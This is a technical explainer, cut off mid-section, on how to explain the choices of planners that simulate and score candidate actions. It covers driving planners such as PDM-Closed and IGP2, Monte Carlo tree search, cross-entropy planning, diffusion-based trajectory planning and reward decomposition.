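# Explaining planners that simulate candidate actions and score the outcomes

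## What does it mean to plan by simulation, and what would count as explaining the choice?

Many autonomous systems, including self-driving cars, robots and game-playing programs, choose what to do by simulating several possible actions and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. The part of the system that compares the actions is called the planner. An engineer who saves the planner's calculations can later look up which actions it simulated, along with the predicted result and score for each. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, use these records to explain why a system acted as it did.

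### A car behind a slowing vehicle

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour). Forty metres ahead, another vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and slowing by 1 metre per second every second. The self-driving car could brake firmly, ease off and follow, or change lanes and keep its speed. Each option is a candidate, meaning an action or series of actions that the planner considers. Engineers call the car that the planner controls the ego vehicle.

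To compare candidates, the planner needs a description of the present situation, called the state, which here includes the position, speed and lane of both vehicles. It also needs a forward model, which takes a state and an action (say, half a second of braking) and predicts the next state. Engineers can write a forward model by hand from the laws of motion and some assumptions about other drivers. Researchers usually call a forward model learned from data a world model. The planner feeds each predicted state back into the model together with the next action, and the resulting chain of states is a rollout, one simulated future. The rollout's length is its horizon.

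A planner's choice can depend on its horizon. Suppose the ego vehicle held its speed and lane. After *t* seconds, the gap to the vehicle ahead would be 40 − 5*t* − *t*²/2 metres, which is 12 metres after four seconds and less than zero after six. A planner with a six-second horizon would predict a crash, but one with a four-second horizon would not, and may rank holding speed above every other action.

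A reward function scores the states or outcomes in these simulated futures, with higher scores being better. In driving, it often adds up several components, such as progress, comfort and the absence of collisions. Many planners also add a value estimate, the total future reward expected from the last simulated state onward, to account for what happens after the horizon. If the simulation ended with the car twelve metres behind a vehicle that was nine metres per second slower, a good value estimate would be very low, so even the planner with the short horizon would avoid the action that led there.

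The basic rule is to choose the candidate with the highest expected sum of rewards under the forward model. For a candidate *c* made up of actions *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on, with horizon *H*, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^{H}\, V(s_H)\right]$$

where *s* stands for a predicted state, *r* for the reward, *V* for the value estimate, and γ for a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The 𝔼 means an average over the futures that the forward model allows, weighted by their probabilities. The rule inherits any fault in the model. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual formal framework, the Markov decision process, as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function that gives the real probability of each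 next state. The forward model is only the planner's stand-in for that transition function.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, which leaves out discounting and the value estimate, the rule awards one point for every ten metres travelled in six seconds. It subtracts a few points for harsh movements, and 100 points multiplied by the predicted probability of a crash.

| Candidate | Progress | Comfort | Collision | Total |
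|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake firmly | 8 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Follow | 11 | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| Change lane | 15 | −1 | −2 | 12 |

The planner changes lane, even though that candidate carries the highest predicted risk of a crash, 2 per cent in this deliberately crude example.

### Reactive policies, and simulation that happens only in training

A reactive policy maps an observation straight to an action, as when a neural network takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle. Such a network might move over behind a slowing vehicle just as well as a planner would, without necessarily representing a future in which the car stayed where it was. Researchers can still use feature attribution to measure which parts of the image most influenced the output. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that this does not show how the action serves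 the system's longer-term objective, or how the system expects to deal with the consequences. A planner's simulations provide more material for an explanation. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, based their explanations of board-game moves on the simulated futures that the program had searched, because the program had derived its choice from them.

A system can have a forward model without being a planner in this sense. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) separates two uses of the model. In decision-time planning, or "planning in the now", the system runs the model forward from the current state to select one action. In background planning, it uses simulated experience to improve a stored policy or stored value estimates, then acts by a quick lookup. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization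 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero, a program that plays board and video games, among the decision-time planners.

DreamerV3 uses simulation to learn how to act, but not to choose each action. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes three neural networks: a world model that predicts outcomes, a critic that estimates value, and an actor that picks actions. The actor learns entirely from imagined rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps, and the critic estimates the reward beyond that. With a single configuration, the system handled more than 150 tasks, and it learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. When it acts, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning". If a car with this design changed lane, there would be no record of simulated alternatives to examine, because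 it would not have simulated any when it made the choice. An engineer could run the world model afterwards to simulate some, and they might well be informative, but the car would not have used them to choose.

Decision-time planners usually discard their local value estimates once they have selected an action, as Alver and Precup note, so a record of the planning exists only if someone saves it. The border between planners and reactive policies is also not perfectly sharp. The usual definition of decision-time planning requires an explicit world model, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops that requirement to cover planning that arises inside a network built without a forward model. Any such plan would be part of the network's internal activity, where no one could read it directly.

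### Why "it scored highest" is not enough

Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. We could answer from the table that changing lanes scored 12 and the alternatives scored 9 and 4. That is true, but the planner always chooses the highest-scoring action, so we could give the same kind of answer for anything the car did. The passenger learns little except that the planner was working normally.

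In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) made the same complaint about the explanation "because it got me closer to the goal". They also rejected showing users a planner's internal scores unless someone first translates them into terms the users understand. In their view, a person who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that the system must have and the person lacks.

The lane change has several such pieces. The passenger may want to know which outcomes the planner predicted, for instance that staying behind would lose 40 metres of progress in six seconds. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) centres its explanations on the chain of events that the system intended to follow from its action. Or the passenger may want to know which part of the reward decided the choice. The lane change scored four points better than following on progress and one point worse on collision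 risk. Somebody who cares less about arriving early could fairly object to that trade, and Fox and colleagues hold that an explanation should reveal any mismatch between the planner's measure and the questioner's.

The slowing vehicle, its distance and the space in the next lane all entered the calculation, but the totals also don't show which of them would have changed the result if it had been different. Nor do they show whether the predictions were right. Perhaps the other driver braked for a second and sped up again, in which case following would have had almost no downside. Because the car changed lane, nobody could see what would have happened if it had followed.

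### Facts, foils and counterfactuals

People who ask why something happened usually have some alternative in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms for the event and the alternative. The fact is what happened, here the lane change, and the foil is what the questioner expected or had in mind instead. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the fact occurred rather than the foil.

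The choice of foil changes what counts as a good answer. "Because the vehicle ahead was slowing" explains why the car changed lanes instead of carrying on as before. It fails if the passenger meant "why didn't you brake?", since a slowing vehicle is an equally good reason to brake. A good answer to that question would mention that the next lane was free and that hard braking would have been slow and unpleasant. Passengers often leave the foil unstated, so an explanation system has to work out which one they mean.

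Knowing the foil makes the choice easier to explain. Lipton argued that a contrastive explanation needs only the differences between the fact and the foil, not every cause. In the table, changing lane and following both lose one point for comfort, so the explanation can leave comfort out. He also required that fact and foil have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Planners meet this condition unusually well, because every candidate starts from the same state and runs through the same forward model.

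Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the claim that all why-questions have a foil. They argue that some questions come from plain curiosity and call for an unbroken causal story. They also distinguish questions that contrast two times, such as why the car changed lane now and not ten seconds ago. Answering such a question requires a record of the decision at each time.

Miller uses "foil" for an alternative to the event being explained and "counterfactual" for a case in which a possible cause of that event is absent. If the event is a lane change, "the car follows" is a foil and "the vehicle ahead holds its speed" is a counterfactual. If the car would have stayed in its lane had the vehicle ahead held its speed, then the slowing was a cause of the lane change. One way to find out is counterfactual simulation, a rollout in which something differs from what happened. People seem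 to do a version of this mentally. In an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues that Miller describes, participants judged whether one ball's collision with another had caused the second ball to go through a gate or miss it. Eye tracking showed that they followed the path the second ball would have taken without the collision.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to almost the same situation as the one above. Another vehicle cuts in and slows down, and the autonomous car changes lane. From simulated alternatives, the system produces two answers that are far more useful than a total of 12. The first gives the purpose of the lane change, "To decrease the time to reach the goal". When the passenger asks why changing lane was faster, the second gives the mechanism, which is that the other vehicle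 is slower and decelerating.

### Faithful is not the same as accurate

Suppose the car approaches a person standing at the kerb. The forward model predicts with near certainty that the person will step into the road. Every candidate action that keeps the car moving receives the collision penalty, so the planner brakes hard. The person was waiting for a bus, though, and does not step into the road.

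Suppose a car brakes because its planner predicted that a pedestrian would step out, and the prediction was wrong. "The car braked because it predicted that the pedestrian would step out" is still a faithful explanation, meaning that it reports what determined the planner's choice. Suppose also that a traffic light further on was turning red. "The car braked for the red light" is unfaithful if the planner would have ranked its candidates in the same order with the light green, even though the light is real and most passengers would accept it as a sensible reason to brake.

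This use of "faithful" comes largely from research on language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They insist that researchers should be able to explain a system's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and that human judgements of an explanation's quality cannot establish whether it is faithful. A definition by Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), likewise separates a description of the system's decision process from a correct argument about the task. The red-light story is a correct argument for braking, but it does not help an engineer find the fault in the pedestrian model.

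When predictions are probabilities, judging their accuracy takes many similar cases. If the model had predicted a one in ten chance that the person would step out, the person staying put would not show that the prediction was bad, and braking might still have been the best choice.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation always approximates the reasoning it describes and so loses some information, which makes "faithful enough for this purpose" a more realistic standard than yes or no. They also warn against accepting a designer's claim that a system is inherently interpretable without checking it. This applies to planners, because a log may show that gentle braking scored best even though a separate emergency system, absent from the log, stopped the car.

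### Who wants to know

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends partly on who it is for. Omeiza and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, divide the audience into end users and society, technical groups such as developers, and regulatory bodies, in which they include insurers. Only 67 of the 135 papers that *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) reviewed specified whom their explanations were for.

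A passenger needs a short, prompt explanation in ordinary language. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports that a counterintuitive manoeuvre can make riders anxious and distrustful even when it is reasonable from the system's side, so an explanation is often most useful a few seconds after a surprise. Developers want details that a passenger would find useless, such as the runner-up's score or the step at which a rollout diverged from what happened. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most existing methods are designed for developers rather than passengers. An accident investigator needs the original record to survive the crash in order to establish what the planner predicted at the time, whether that prediction was reasonable, and who chose the reward that turned it into an action.

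These needs can conflict. Miller observes that if an explanation is meant to win a person's trust, persuading them that the decision was correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. The red-light story might calm a passenger, but it would mislead an investigator about why the car stopped.

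## How do these planners generate, simulate and choose?

How a planner generates its candidate actions affects what an investigator can recover after a crash. Some planners score a short list that programmers fixed in advance. Others build a tree of possible futures. Still others sample action sequences at random and use the best to generate better ones.

### A fixed list of candidates

PDM-Closed is a driving planner that runs entirely on hand-written rules and scores 15 candidates for each decision. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for nuPlan, a simulator that reconstructs traffic scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A version of the planner won the 2023 nuPlan planning challenge.

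The planner first searches the map for a sequence of lanes along its route and uses their centreline as its path. It then forecasts where other vehicles and pedestrians will be over the next eight seconds, assuming that each keeps its current speed and direction. This forecast is crude. In the lane-change example, the vehicle ahead was slowing by 1 metre per second every second, so the forecast would put it eight metres too far forward after four seconds. The forecast also ignores what the ego vehicle does, so the record will never contain a future in which another driver makes room for it.

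To make its candidates, PDM-Closed combines five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit) with three positions in the lane (on the centreline, one metre to the left and one metre to the right). Each candidate sets its speed by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following traffic that dates from 2000:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (g_0/g)^2\,\big]$$

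Here *v* is the car's speed and *g* is the gap to the vehicle in front. The programmer chooses the maximum acceleration *a*, the target speed *v*₀, the safety margin *g*₀ and the exponent δ. On an empty road, a slow-moving car accelerates at almost *a*. The bracket shrinks as the car nears the target speed or the gap closes towards the safety margin, and the car brakes when the bracket becomes negative. Every candidate therefore slows down for traffic, including the one that aims for the full speed limit.

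PDM-Closed next simulates each candidate for four seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. A controller turns the intended path into steering and acceleration commands. A "bicycle model", which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel, then predicts how the car would move in response. The planner scores this predicted movement, which may differ slightly from the intended path.

The planner scores each candidate on progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, using a formula much like the one nuPlan uses to grade planners. It selects the highest-scoring candidate and extends it from four seconds to eight, because nuPlan requires an eight-second path.

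An engineer who saved all this would have an unusually readable record. Each candidate would have a plain description, such as "60 per cent of the speed limit, one metre left of centre", along with 40 predicted states, the forecast for everyone else on the road, and a separate number for each component of the score.

The eight-second path is a less reliable guide to the decision. The planner compared the candidates before it generated the second half of the path, so nothing in that half can be a reason for the choice. The version that won the challenge also used a neural network to adjust the path beyond the first two seconds, in order to do better on a separate forecasting test. Since nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, the adjustment did not change how the car drove. If a passenger saw the full path on a screen, most of what they saw would have had no effect on how the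 car moved.

### When another rule overrides the score

PDM-Closed also discards the selected candidate and makes an emergency stop if it predicts that the candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds.

The emergency brake is a separate rule, not one of the 15 candidates, so it would be false to say that the car braked because braking scored highest. A faithful explanation would be that the best candidate was heading for a collision within two seconds, so the rule replaced it. To explain this, an engineer has to log whether the rule fired, which candidate it replaced and when the planner expected the collision. Otherwise the log will show a winning candidate that the car never carried out.

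*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adds a different rule to the same planner. If all 15 candidates score zero, because each would crash, leave the road or fail to make progress, a reactive policy trained by reinforcement learning takes control. The planner's record then shows why the car abandoned the 15 candidates, but not why it acted as it did next. People are likely to want explanations most in these situations.

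### What PDM-Closed could not do

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues reported results for PDM-Closed on 1,118 scenarios in nuPlan, which scores driving from 0 to 100. PDM-Closed scored 92 when the other vehicles reacted to it and 93 when they replayed their recorded movements. Under the same two conditions, a planner that used the Intelligent Driver Model alone scored 77 and 76, and the best neural network tested scored 72 and 73. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed's score fell to 88 without the range of candidate speeds, to 89 without the candidate lane positions and to 86 without the forecast.

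Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. Several newer planners match or slightly exceed them on the same test, and the test favored planners of this type. Dauner and colleagues acknowledged that its simulated drivers were unrealistically passive. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with more realistic ones, and rule-based planners' scores dropped.

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) introduced interPlan, a harder benchmark of 80 unusual situations made by adding obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed scored 42, the best result of any existing planner they tried but less than half its score on ordinary driving.

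| Situation | PDM-Closed | Intelligent Driver Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Edging around a parked vehicle | 74 | 0 |
| Changing lanes (light, medium or heavy traffic) | 62 | 61 |
| Pedestrians crossing unexpectedly | 48 | 66 |
| Passing a construction zone | 18 | 0 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 |
| Passing an accident | 0 | 0 |

Most of these results follow from the list of candidates. The planner did well at passing parked cars, where a shift of one metre is sometimes enough. Getting around two crashed vehicles that block the lane takes a larger shift, so the car stopped behind them and stayed there. *SAH-Drive* (2025) shows the same behaviour at accidents and construction zones. The score of 62 for lane changes is misleading because the planner earned it by driving safely and comfortably without ever reaching the target lane.

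In the pedestrian scenarios, however, PDM-Closed did worse than the simpler model it builds on. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute this to its short horizon. In two scenarios, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that horizon, and in another the car swerved past the pedestrians at high speed when it should have stopped. They give the horizon as two seconds, whereas the original paper gives four. Either way, the planner scores only the next few seconds, so slowing early for a danger beyond them does not improve its score.

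Suppose a passenger stuck behind the accident asks why the car doesn't drive around it. An explanation system that searched the record for the nearest alternative might answer that moving one metre to the left would cause a collision. This is true but misleading, because it suggests that the planner examined a way around and found it unsafe, when none of its candidates went around the accident. If the planner uses a fixed list of candidates, the explanation system can check this with certainty and should answer that the planner did not consider driving around.

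Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, tested this diagnosis by repairing the planner. They found that PDM-Closed computed its possible paths only once, at the start of each scenario, so if something later blocked them, it kept scoring variations of the same paths. Their planner, RAD, computes new paths at every step and adds neighbouring lanes and a set of manoeuvres taken from human driving. It scored 72 on interPlan. On Test14-Hard, a set of scenes chosen because PDM-Closed had trouble with them, the score rose from 75.19 to 80.53.

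Besides adding more candidates, RAD gives them credit for getting closer to the destination and relaxes some traffic rules when the road is blocked. On a subset of interPlan scenes, the first change in scoring raised the score from 84.31 to 90.22, and the second raised it to 92.99. Without these changes, a planner could simulate a safe way around an accident and still reject it for crossing into the oncoming lane. The car would stay stopped, just as if the planner had never generated that path, but the passenger would need a different explanation.

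### Growing a tree of possible futures

A fixed list becomes unwieldy when the planner must choose a series of actions. Six options at each of five decisions give 7,776 possible sequences, and a game such as Go has far more. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) samples some of these sequences, focusing mostly on those that look promising. The computer scientist Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006, in work on programs that play Go.

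The search builds a tree in which each node is a state, each branch is an action, and the root is the current state. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method, divides each round of the search into four phases.

In the selection phase, the program starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing one branch at each node, until it reaches an action it has not tried. In the expansion phase, it adds the state that this action leads to. In the simulation phase, it plays on from the new state, often with random actions, until the game ends. Some programs save time by using a neural network to estimate the result instead. In the backpropagation phase, the program goes back up the path it took, adding one to each node's visit count and the result to each node's running total. It repeats these four phases until it runs out of time or completes a set number of rounds.

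During selection the program faces a dilemma. If it always followed the branch with the best results so far, one unlucky early simulation could make it ignore a good action for good. If it divided its time equally, it would waste most of it on bad actions. The usual solution is a rule called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound", which *Elastic Monte Carlo Tree Search with State Abstraction for Strategy Game Playing* (2022) gives in essentially this form:

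$$\text{UCB1}(a) = \bar{x}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_a$ is the mean result of the simulations that took action *a* from this node, *n*ₐ is the number of those simulations (the action's visit count), *N* is the total number of simulations that have passed through the node, and ln is the natural logarithm. The programmer sets the constant *c*, and a larger value produces more exploration. The program follows the branch with the largest value of the whole expression. The second term is a bonus for actions the program has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the program tries the action and slowly grows while the program tries others.

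Suppose a driving planner has run 30 simulations, with results between 0 and 1 and *c* set to 0.5. It has tried staying in lane 20 times, with a mean of 0.60, and changing lane 10 times, with a mean of 0.55. The bonuses are 0.21 and 0.29, so the totals are 0.81 and 0.84. The planner therefore simulates changing lane next, even though staying in lane has the higher mean so far.

When the search ends, the program needs a separate rule for choosing the action to carry out. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering* (2020) lists several rules. The program can take the action with the highest mean score, take the one with the most visits, or keep searching until one action has both. It can also take the action whose mean score is highest after a deduction for uncertainty. *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026), which applies the method to Go, typically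 runs 5,000 search rounds per move and then plays the most visited move.

These rules can disagree. If the next two simulations in the example both change lane and both score a perfect 1, the mean for changing lane rises to 0.625, slightly above the mean for staying. Staying in lane still has more visits, 20 against 12. If time runs out then, a program that chooses by mean changes lane, while one that chooses by visits stays. An explanation therefore has to cite the quantity the program used to choose. "The planner simulated this option most often" gives the reason for the choice if the program chooses by visits, but if it chooses by mean, the visit count is a side effect.

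### Tree search on the road

IGP2 applies tree search to driving. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues designed it so that people could understand its predictions and plans (*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, 2020). Gyevnar and colleagues later used simulated alternatives to explain one of its lane changes.

Each branch of IGP2's tree is a whole manoeuvre, which the paper calls a macro action. Macro actions have names a passenger would recognise, such as "continue", "change left", "exit right" and "stop". "Exit right" means following the lane to the exit point, giving way to traffic and then turning. Since a single macro action can last many seconds, a tree five levels deep covers much more of a journey than PDM-Closed's four seconds.

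Before it searches, IGP2 estimates where the other drivers are going. For each vehicle nearby it lists possible goals, such as the exits from a junction, and asks how sensible the vehicle's movements so far would be if the driver had that goal. It calculates this as

$$L = e^{\,\bar{r}-\hat{r}}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the best possible drive to the goal from the place where IGP2 first saw the vehicle. The other term, $\bar{r}$, is the reward for what the driver actually did, followed by the best possible drive from there. If the driver has behaved perfectly for that goal, the two are equal and *L* is 1. If the driver has wasted two points of reward, *L* falls to about 0.14. IGP2 multiplies *L* by the goal's prior probability, which was the same for every goal in the experiments, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

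In one test scene, a vehicle ahead moves from the left lane to the right. A driver going straight on would have no reason to do this, so IGP2 raises the probability that the vehicle is about to exit. Vehicles slow down to exit, so IGP2 changes lane to avoid getting stuck behind it.

Each round of the search starts by sampling a goal and a route for every other vehicle from these probabilities. The other vehicles follow those routes while the ego vehicle tries a series of macro actions, which it selects with the UCB1 rule. A round ends when the ego vehicle crashes, reaches its own goal or has used five macro actions. If it reaches the goal, its reward depends on how long it took, how smoothly it drove, how sharply it turned and how far it was from the vehicle in front.

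IGP2 uses each result to update a stored value for every macro action on the path. The last macro action's value is the average of its results so far. Each earlier one's value moves towards the best value found at the next node, as if the car were certain to make the best choice there. After 30 rounds, IGP2 carries out the macro action with the highest value at the root, regardless of visit counts. It repeats the search once a second.

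Albrecht and colleagues ran 100 variations of each of four scenes in simulation. In one, the ego vehicle needs to enter a road on which another vehicle has stopped to wait for a gap. IGP2 infers which way the other driver intends to turn and predicts that the other vehicle will have to keep waiting, so the ego vehicle pulls out in front of it. This took 7.24 seconds on average, compared with 9.80 seconds for a version that assumed constant speeds and 12.89 seconds for a cautious version that always gave way.

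Sampling several possible goals for each vehicle also made the planner safer. In scenes where another driver slowed down as if to exit or stop and then suddenly accelerated, IGP2 had no collisions, while a version that considered only the most likely goal and route for each vehicle collided in 2 to 3 per cent of cases. Planning further ahead helped too. A planner that compared only single macro actions, each followed by "continue", did not complete any of the routes through two simulated towns, because it often took a wrong turn.

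Unlike PDM-Closed, IGP2 lets an engineer save the estimated goals of other drivers, the sequences of macro actions that the search tried, and a value and a visit count for each branch. The engineer can read an explanation such as "The car pulled out because the other driver was probably waiting to turn" almost directly from the goal probabilities.

The record can also miss unlikely goals. In more than half of searches with 30 rounds, a driver's goal with a 2 per cent probability will never appear. If the driver then pursues that goal, the investigator may find that the planner gave it a probability but never simulated it. The values can also be ambiguous. In the experiments, a crash received a reward of −1, and so did running out of macro actions before reaching the goal. A very low value for "continue" could therefore mean that the planner predicted a collision, or only that the goal was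 too far away. To tell a passenger which it was, someone would have to save the simulated drives and how each one ended.

### Sampling, keeping the best and sampling again

Macro actions suit driving, because drivers do a fairly small number of things. A robot arm has no small set of actions to choose from, because it must choose a continuous quantity for every joint at every moment. Many planners for such systems use the cross-entropy method, for which *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) cites a 1999 article by the mathematician Reuven Rubinstein. *world2vec* (2026) describes it as a method that "samples action sequences, keeps the best ones, and refits the sampling distribution".

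Suppose a planner must choose only how hard a car should accelerate or brake. It starts with a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread of 2 metres per second squared, and draws perhaps a hundred values from it. It runs each value through the forward model, scores the outcomes and keeps the best few. If those lie around −1.2, with a spread of 0.25, it draws the next hundred values from a bell curve with that centre and spread. After several rounds, nearly all the samples are close together. A real planner does the same for a whole sequence of actions, with a separate bell curve for each number in the sequence. It usually carries out only the first action or the first few, observes what happens and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. One planner in *world2vec*, which controls a simulated pendulum, runs six rounds for each decision and looks 0.96 seconds ahead.

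Such a planner produces a large record, and the last round, though the most obvious place to look, is the least useful for explaining its choice. The top two candidates in that round may be braking at 1.21 and 1.20 metres per second squared, a difference too small to be worth explaining. Candidates that a person would recognise as real alternatives, such as not braking at all, appear mainly in the first round, so an engineer who wants to explain the choice needs to save the early rounds too. If the program outputs the centre of the final bell curve instead of one of its samples, it may carry out an action that it never simulated.

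The predicted states may also be hard to read. *LaLa-World* (2026) traces a line of planners that learn their forward models from data. One of them, PlaNet, applies the cross-entropy method to a "latent" state, a list of numbers into which a neural network has compressed the camera image. PlaNet's training included reconstructing the image from those numbers, so an engineer can convert a predicted state back into a picture. Some recent planners have no reward function and look for actions that will bring the world closer to a goal image. Their record contains only a measure of how far each predicted future is from that image, without scores for progress or comfort.

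### Learning which candidates to propose

If an obstacle can be passed on the left or on the right, the best samples will fall into two groups, and a single bell curve fitted to both will be centred on the obstacle. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) addresses this well-known weakness by replacing the bell curves with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. In this method, called Generative Trajectory Planning (GTP), the model turns random noise step by step into sequences of actions that suit the current state.

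GTP also learns its other components: a reward model, a value model and several forward models, which the paper calls dynamics models. Each dynamics model yields its own score for a candidate, again by summing the rewards and adding a final value estimate, and these scores will differ. While gathering experience, GTP uses the highest score, which encourages it to try candidates that might turn out well. When it updates its value model, it uses the median, which is harder for one overoptimistic model to distort.

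The search proceeds one action at a time. GTP draws a batch of action sequences from the diffusion model and keeps those whose first actions score best. It fixes the first action in each and makes several copies. Then it partly scrambles the remaining actions with noise and has the diffusion model restore them, so that each copy continues slightly differently. It scores the copies on their first two actions, keeps the best, fixes the second action, and so on up to the horizon. Finally, it takes the sequence with the highest score and carries out its first action.

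The researchers measured how much the source of the candidates matters by giving a cross-entropy planner the same learned dynamics and value models and changing only how it proposed actions.

| Task (success rate, per cent) | Cross-entropy, no value estimate | Cross-entropy with value estimate | GTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 40 | 78 | 100 |
| Picking up and placing an object | 33 | 68 | 98 |
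| Sliding an object to a target | 50 | 67 | 76 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, from camera images | 16 | 33 | 99 |

The gap between the last two columns shows that explanations can miss important causes of failure if they mention only predictions and scores. Both planners used the same model of how the world works, but one failed in two thirds of its attempts at the block task while the other almost always succeeded. The failures were largely due to candidates that the planner never proposed. An engineer can read PDM-Closed's list of candidates in the program, but GTP's list comes from a neural network trained on sequences that scored well in earlier planning, and the engineer can't learn from the record why the network left something out.

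The first two columns show that adding the value estimate roughly doubled the success rate in three of the four tasks. A robot may therefore choose one action over another mainly because of this estimate, a single number assigned to the last predicted state. An explanation that describes only the simulated steps would leave out that reason.

A longer horizon makes the planner rely more heavily on the dynamics models, though it may reduce the dependence on that number. The researchers tried horizons of 1 to 16 steps on two tasks. Performance on both improved as the horizon grew to four steps. With longer horizons, performance at sliding an object stopped improving, and a simulated running robot did worse. The researchers attribute the robot's decline to the difficulty of predicting a body that keeps striking the ground.

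A complete record of one GTP decision would include the sequences it kept and discarded at each stage, and each dynamics model's predicted future. An engineer could then see whether the models' predictions for the chosen action were similar, or whether GTP chose it because of one optimistic prediction. GTP can also run in a faster mode, in which the diffusion model supplies an action directly, without a search. The robot may behave much the same in this mode, but there are no scored alternatives to record.

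## How can the parts of the reward explain why one action beat another?

Reward decomposition explains a planner's choice by comparing candidates one reward component at a time. If a car changed lanes and a passenger asks why it didn't follow the vehicle ahead, an explanation system subtracts each component's score for following from its score for changing lanes. Each difference is a reason for or against the lane change.

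### One value for each component

Researchers first split rewards into components to make learning faster. In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used the split to explain decisions. They give the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. The total value of swerving doesn't show whether it scored well because it brought the car closer to the goal or because it avoided a crash. They therefore write the value of an action *a* in a state *s* as a sum over the components *c*:

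$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

*Q* is the total future reward expected after the action, and *Q*ₙ with *n* = *c* is the part that comes from one component. To explain why the system chose action *a* (the fact) over action *b* (the foil), they calculate a difference for every component:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)$$

A positive difference in a reward component favours the chosen action (the fact), and a negative one favours the alternative (the foil). The differences add up exactly to the gap between the two actions' total rewards. Researchers usually draw them as a bar chart. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested such charts with non-experts in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*. Gyevnar and colleagues' system also compares reward components, using new simulations.

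Juozapaitis and colleagues worked with programs that had learned a value for each action and did not simulate anything before acting. With a planner, the rewards within a rollout are easier to break down, because the engineer can add up each component over the steps. The value estimate for everything after the horizon is harder to break down. If it is a single number, the chart needs a bar labelled "everything later", and the value in that bar may have decided the choice. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a strategy-game planner that avoids this problem because its value estimate is a list of probabilities, one for each way a player can win.

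However, learning a separate estimate for each component can lead to poor choices. A method called HRA trains each estimate as if the program would afterwards pursue that component alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world containing treasure, gold, a monster and cliffs. The program reached the square directly below a treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. According to its component values, taking the treasure would end the game, whereas walking into the wall would leave time to collect both the gold and the treasure. The sum counted both rewards because each was estimated as if the program would go for it next.

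A bar chart of those values would be faithful, because the imaginary gold did decide the choice, but the prediction behind it was false. In the researchers' own method, every component's estimate assumes the same next action, the one with the highest total. They proved that the estimates converge on the correct values if the program can store a separate number for every state and action. HRA has still remained in use for explanation. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used it for simulated highway driving and the game Pacman in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

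### Finding the few reasons that matter

A full list of differences can be too long to be useful. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention a program for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had more than ten components. They propose a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose a planner with six components changed lane, and the differences from following were these invented numbers:

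| Component | Changing lane minus following |
|---|---|
| Progress | +5 |
| Gap to other vehicles | +4 |
| Energy use | +1 |
| Comfort | −4 |
| Keeping to one lane | −2 |
| Distance from the exit lane | −1 |

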